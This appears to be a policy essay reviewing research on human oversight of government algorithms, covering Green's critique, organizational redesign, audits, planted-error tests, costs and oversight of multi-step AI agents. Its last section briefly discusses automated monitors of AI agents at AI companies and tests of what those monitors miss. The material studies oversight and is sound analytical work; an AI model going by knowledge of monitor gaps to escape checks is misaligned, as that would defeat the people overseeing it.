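In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned the Allegheny tool or risk scores in American criminal justice. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasize the official's discretion to disagree, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

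Green first objects that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. A ban on "solely" automated decisions gives agencies a reason to add a person who signs everything. Discretion gives staff real power, but they often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the documents precisely defines "meaningful" involvement. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information, but experiments have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations and that automation bias persists after training.

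He also objects that oversight rules protect the people who chose bad systems and make those systems easier to adopt. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff make the final decision. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

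Green thinks that frequent overrides are a poor remedy for an untrustworthy algorithm, and that officials who expect staff to overrule it often should improve it or stop using it. He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use the score if it can never change a sentence, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

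He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a justification. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how far it can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

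| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green would also require an agency that wants people and software to work together to show that the combination improves decisions. He suggests testing it in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. Green would presume that human oversight does not work, so the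 agency would bear the burden of proof throughout.

The evidence since 2022 supports Green's demand for testing more than his pessimism about reviewers. He relied heavily on laboratory experiments and mentioned only as an exception that staff in Allegheny had handled wrong scores well. Sweden's screening trial has since tested staff and software together on real patients, much as he recommends, and the combination did well.

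Democratic approval is less certain to help. Australia's Aged Care Rules went before a Senate committee, but nobody there raised a ban on overrides. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check but had no vote. Leaving decisions to people when evidence is missing, as Green prefers, can also do harm, since unaided staff make mistakes too. In Larimer County's randomized trial, giving screeners a score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. But Green says an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways.

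### The reply that organizations can design a workable job

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it warns that reviewers cannot make up for the flaws of a defective system and recommends public evaluation before use. But it argues that organizations can make review effective by changing the conditions in which reviewers work.

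The proposed organizational measures are mostly ordinary good management. Reviewers need stable contracts, reasonable hours and enough time for the task. They must be able to override the software without fearing for their jobs. Their training should include examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that seeing failures can reduce automation bias. When something goes wrong, the organization should look for causes in the design of the alerts and procedures before blaming the person on duty.

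Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also cites a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training them to understand the software would not be enough if they believed their employer wanted something other than fairness.

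Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists who similarly regarded oversight as something an organization must design, measure and revise repeatedly. Their proposed measures include the system's performance with and without oversight, the reviewer's mental workload, the time taken to resolve a problem, and the cost. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the design of the reviewer's job is a critical part of oversight that researchers have overlooked.

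The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, including Langer, turns this approach into a model of who oversees what. A "task layer" contains people's work with the AI system. The members of a surrounding "oversight layer" receive information about the task and can intervene. An organization can add further layers to watch the overseers, up to regulators and government. A hospital could use the model to look for missing connections between layers. In the veterans' hospitals, for example, information about errors in drafted notes had no reliable route from the ward to the patient-safety center.

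The model does not show that a redesigned job will work, and the evidence on individual measures is mixed. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, reviewed 21 empirical studies of public bodies. Training often helped staff interpret a system's output, but in some organizations it made them rely on the system more and weakened oversight. Measures such as training and new roles improved accountability in nine cases and left accountability gaps in 16.

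Green accepts that research can probably improve oversight to some extent, and the defenders of better design accept that oversight must be tested. They disagree mainly about what an agency may do before the test results are available. Green also objects that if a system is unjust even when it is accurate, a competent reviewer makes it harder to argue against. Testing cannot resolve that objection.

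### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

One cell of Green's table covers decisions left mostly or entirely to the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. Suppose software gets 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct half of these errors but also wrongly change 2 percent of the 980 correct results, adding about 20 new errors. The office then has about 30 errors instead of 20, and it has also paid for the review.

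In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *s* is the share of correct results that they spoil. With an error rate of 2 percent and half of the errors caught, reviewers must spoil no more than about 1 percent of the correct results. The more accurate the software, the stricter this limit becomes. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, however. Spanish police might reasonably accept many needless patrols to prevent one killing.

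An agency that wants to stop routine review could first audit a random sample of cases. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, suggests that about 3/*q* audits without an error are enough, where *q* is the highest error rate at which skipping review is acceptable. If the true rate were *q*, that many clean audits in a row would occur only about 5 percent of the time. A limit of 4.5 percent requires 67 clean audits, and a limit of one in 1,000 requires 3,000. The result applies only to the kind of task audited, and a software update would be a good reason to repeat the audits.

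Once routine review is gone, people depend on audits and appeals to correct mistakes. Audits usually come after the decision, when a family may already have lost its benefit. Appeals require the person to notice the error and have the energy to contest it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, grades appeals by who bears the burden. The grade is low if the recipient bears it, higher if the agency suspends sanctions during the review, and highest if the state also bears the cost of its errors. Australia's aged-care appeals would probably get the low grade, because applicants must ask for a review and live with the level they dispute in the meantime.

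Removing all reviewers also removes the good ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, possibly because they were better at picking out relevant information. The study covered only 62 judges, so it is weak support for giving particular people the power to override an algorithm. But it suggests that an average for all reviewers can hide a group whose judgment is worth keeping.

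The case for ending routine review is strongest where decisions are frequent and reversible and the agency can find out whether they were right. Parking permit renewals might meet these conditions, but decisions about whether to investigate suspected child neglect would not, because a wrong dismissal may never be discovered. An agency that lets its reviewers go may also be unable to do as Amsterdam did and return to manual work if the software later fails.

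### Audits, override counts and planted errors

In a useful audit, a second person decides a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. The sample includes cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. If 5 percent of an office's decisions are wrong, a sample of 400 cases will usually estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. At 30 minutes per case, the audit takes 200 hours, which is manageable for a large agency but difficult for a small hospital.

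Gagua and colleagues found that audits supported accountability where regulation was strong and the organization had the capacity to follow up, though they sometimes added burdens. In a more fragmented organization, the audit made the system look more transparent to outsiders without making anyone more accountable. An auditor can easily end up checking only that every file has a signature. The EDPS recommends auditing how heavily staff rely on the output, whether they have enough time, and whether their managers welcome disagreement.

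Counting overrides takes much less work, since the software can do it automatically. But the override rate is weak evidence of quality, as the Spanish figure showed, and people still use it as a measure of quality. The EDPS cites that figure as a reason to question whether officers judge independently, which is fair as long as somebody then investigates. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* goes further and uses the frequency of rejections to help decide whether oversight is nominal. An office could improve its rating on that measure by telling staff to reject more recommendations.

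*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) more usefully recommends examining the override rate together with the reasons, the time spent and a close reading of some cases. Changes in the rate and differences between groups are also more informative than its level. If one office's rate suddenly halves, its staff may have stopped checking, or the software may have improved. Green suggests comparing overrides by race, which could reveal selective adherence that the overall rate would not show.

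Planting errors directly measures how often people catch them, because the tester knows the right answer. In airport-style X-ray screening, Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts the image of a fictional weapon or other threat. The screener responds as if it were real and learns immediately whether they caught it. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep people attentive when real failures are rare, but gives no figures for how much detection improves. A welfare office could do the same with invented claims if it removed them before payment. This would be harder to justify on a hospital ward, where a false sepsis alert would take a nurse away from a real patient.

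Somebody has to write realistic test cases and keep changing them, or staff will learn to recognize them. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the sample is so small that the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, so managers should pool results across a team and not rank individuals. An organization could also overestimate its reviewers by planting only obvious mistakes, such as a wrong name, while its real drafts leave out a patient's medication. Even AI companies seem to lack this evidence about their own staff. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), outside testers have planted failures to measure what automated monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after them.

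### Written reasons, protected time, named owners and incident reports

An agency can learn from written reasons which cases its software handles badly, though each reason takes a few minutes to write. If only overrides need a reason, as in Allegheny County, agreeing with the software becomes easier than overriding it, but if every decision needs one, the reasons may become boilerplate. As a compromise, an agency could require reasons for a random sample of both agreements and overrides. In 2022, Green listed written justifications among the measures that researchers still had to evaluate.

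He found more support for having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer, which improved the combined result in some experiments. But reviewers must then do most of the work themselves, so the agency saves little time, and in an emergency there may not be time for this step.

Protected review time is probably the most expensive measure. An office that handles 3,000 cases a month and raises the time for each from two minutes to six needs another 200 hours of work a month. The evidence for protected time is mostly indirect. Research in aviation and similar settings links time pressure to automation bias, but it doesn't establish whether six minutes is enough in a welfare office. Reviewers can also meet a minimum time without thinking about the case, for instance by reading email while the "approve" button stays gray for a minute. Managers would do better to limit the number of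 cases per shift and keep to that limit when a backlog builds up.

Naming an owner is easy, but the owner also needs a budget and the power to suspend the system. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, 2026) describes how a large hospital in Hebei, China, made a dedicated laboratory responsible for its clinical AI. The hospital temporarily suspended one AI-supported service until it had settled who could authorize changes to the model, a good sign that ownership had practical consequences. But the account comes from the hospital's own staff, and its figures, such as more than 24,000 patient interactions, measure use rather than benefit. Elsewhere, Gagua and colleagues found ethics boards that could discuss a system but could not enforce their recommendations.

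Incident reporting takes time, both for the staff who report and for whoever investigates and replies. An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, as in the veterans' hospitals. *Just AI Governance* makes the same point about complaints from the public, who may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. If managers celebrate a fall in reports, staff will probably report less. Better measures are how often reports lead to changes and whether the staff who report hear back.

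### Why organizations pay for too little review

Most of these measures use up time that the software was supposed to save. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 applications a year at 20 minutes each. It buys software that drafts the decisions, assumes that checking a draft takes five minutes, and plans to save 25,000 hours. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the real saving is about 13,300 hours. That might still justify the purchase. But if the finance department has already cut posts based on the first figure, staff are nearly 11,700 hours short and have to check each draft in five minutes.

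Poor checking often makes work for somebody else. *Counting the Bandages* works through an example in which trusting a draft too much saves 21 minutes of checking but carries a 22.5 percent chance of a defect that takes 600 minutes to repair, an average of 135 minutes of later work. The office still looks efficient if another department does the repairs. When an applicant does them, by gathering documents and waiting on the telephone, the time may not appear in any public budget.

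Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that accepting AI output becomes the rational choice for staff when managers reward speed and questioning the output takes more effort than it seems to be worth. In his research, tools that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, which made it harder for them to detect even obvious errors later. A pilot that lasts a few weeks may therefore record the time saved but miss the decline in attention. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

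Responsibility is also divided among too many parties for any one manager to fix this. The vendor knows the model, the technology department runs it, the legal department approves it, and the operational department has the staff and the backlog. Gagua and colleagues found that developers often determined the scope of audits and impact assessments, leaving out people who knew the work. If a review takes too long, the vendor can blame the workflow and the operational manager can blame the software, and both may be partly right.

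*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials about how their agencies supervise digital projects. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility examined a project when something triggered a review, such as a new kind of data. After approval, oversight was generally not continuous. Some officials had reduced a project's scope before these units could see it. Six interviews are too few to represent German government, but the process these officials described is far more reliable at producing signed approvals than at finding errors in daily use.

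Paperwork is easier to complete than a test of whether oversight works, and less likely to embarrass anyone. An agency can show an inspector its training certificates and impact assessment. If it tests its staff by planting 100 errors and they miss 60, it has created evidence that could be used against it. In several of the studies that Gagua and colleagues reviewed, impact assessments brought some improvements during design, but these faded as organizations prioritized documentation over action.

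Outside bodies could do more to reward agencies for honest testing. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes "deference to audit", under which American courts would defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and certain updates would trigger a new public process. One evaluation could cover many decisions, which is attractive because federal agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. However, agencies might tailor their audits to whatever courts accept. Evaluating the model alone would not show whether staff could correct its errors, so the standards would also have to require tests of the staff who review its output.

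### Where to review an agent that takes many steps

An AI agent carries out a series of actions toward a goal, often using other software. For example, an agent handling a housing-benefit claim might read the applicant's letters, look up tax records, request a missing document, calculate the award and draft the decision. If it looks up the wrong person's tax records, the decision letter may still be clear and consistent, and a caseworker who reviews only the letter is unlikely to notice the mistake.

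If staff had to approve every step an AI agent takes, 1,000 claims with 12 steps each would require 12,000 approvals, and staff would soon approve them without checking. But some oversight is still needed, because even if each step is correct 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, about 11 percent of these claims will contain at least one error. An agency could require approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment, and restrict what the agent can do without approval. For the remaining actions, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervisors need a record of what the agent did, whereas a record of predictions may be enough for a scoring tool.

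People can miss errors in such records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display reduced the time participants spent finding errors. This is encouraging, but the display was tested on question-answering tasks, and a benefits officer would also have to know the rules and the applicant's circumstances.

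Faster displays will not help much if the number of actions grows faster than the staff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about programming, where agents can produce far more code than people can review. It also notes that nearly all the oversight research it draws on predates agents that work for long periods. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, other AI systems already do most of the checking at leading AI companies, and less than 0.01 percent of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. A public body that copied this arrangement would need to test both the automated monitor and the people who receive its warnings.

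Agents also work across departments. The housing-benefit agent uses tax data, sends official letters and changes payment records, so an approval from one unit covers only part of what it does. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agencies need continuous oversight by the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. Those departments know the work best and are most likely to recognize a wrong award. But the officials in the study said their colleagues were already overloaded and saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as another burden.
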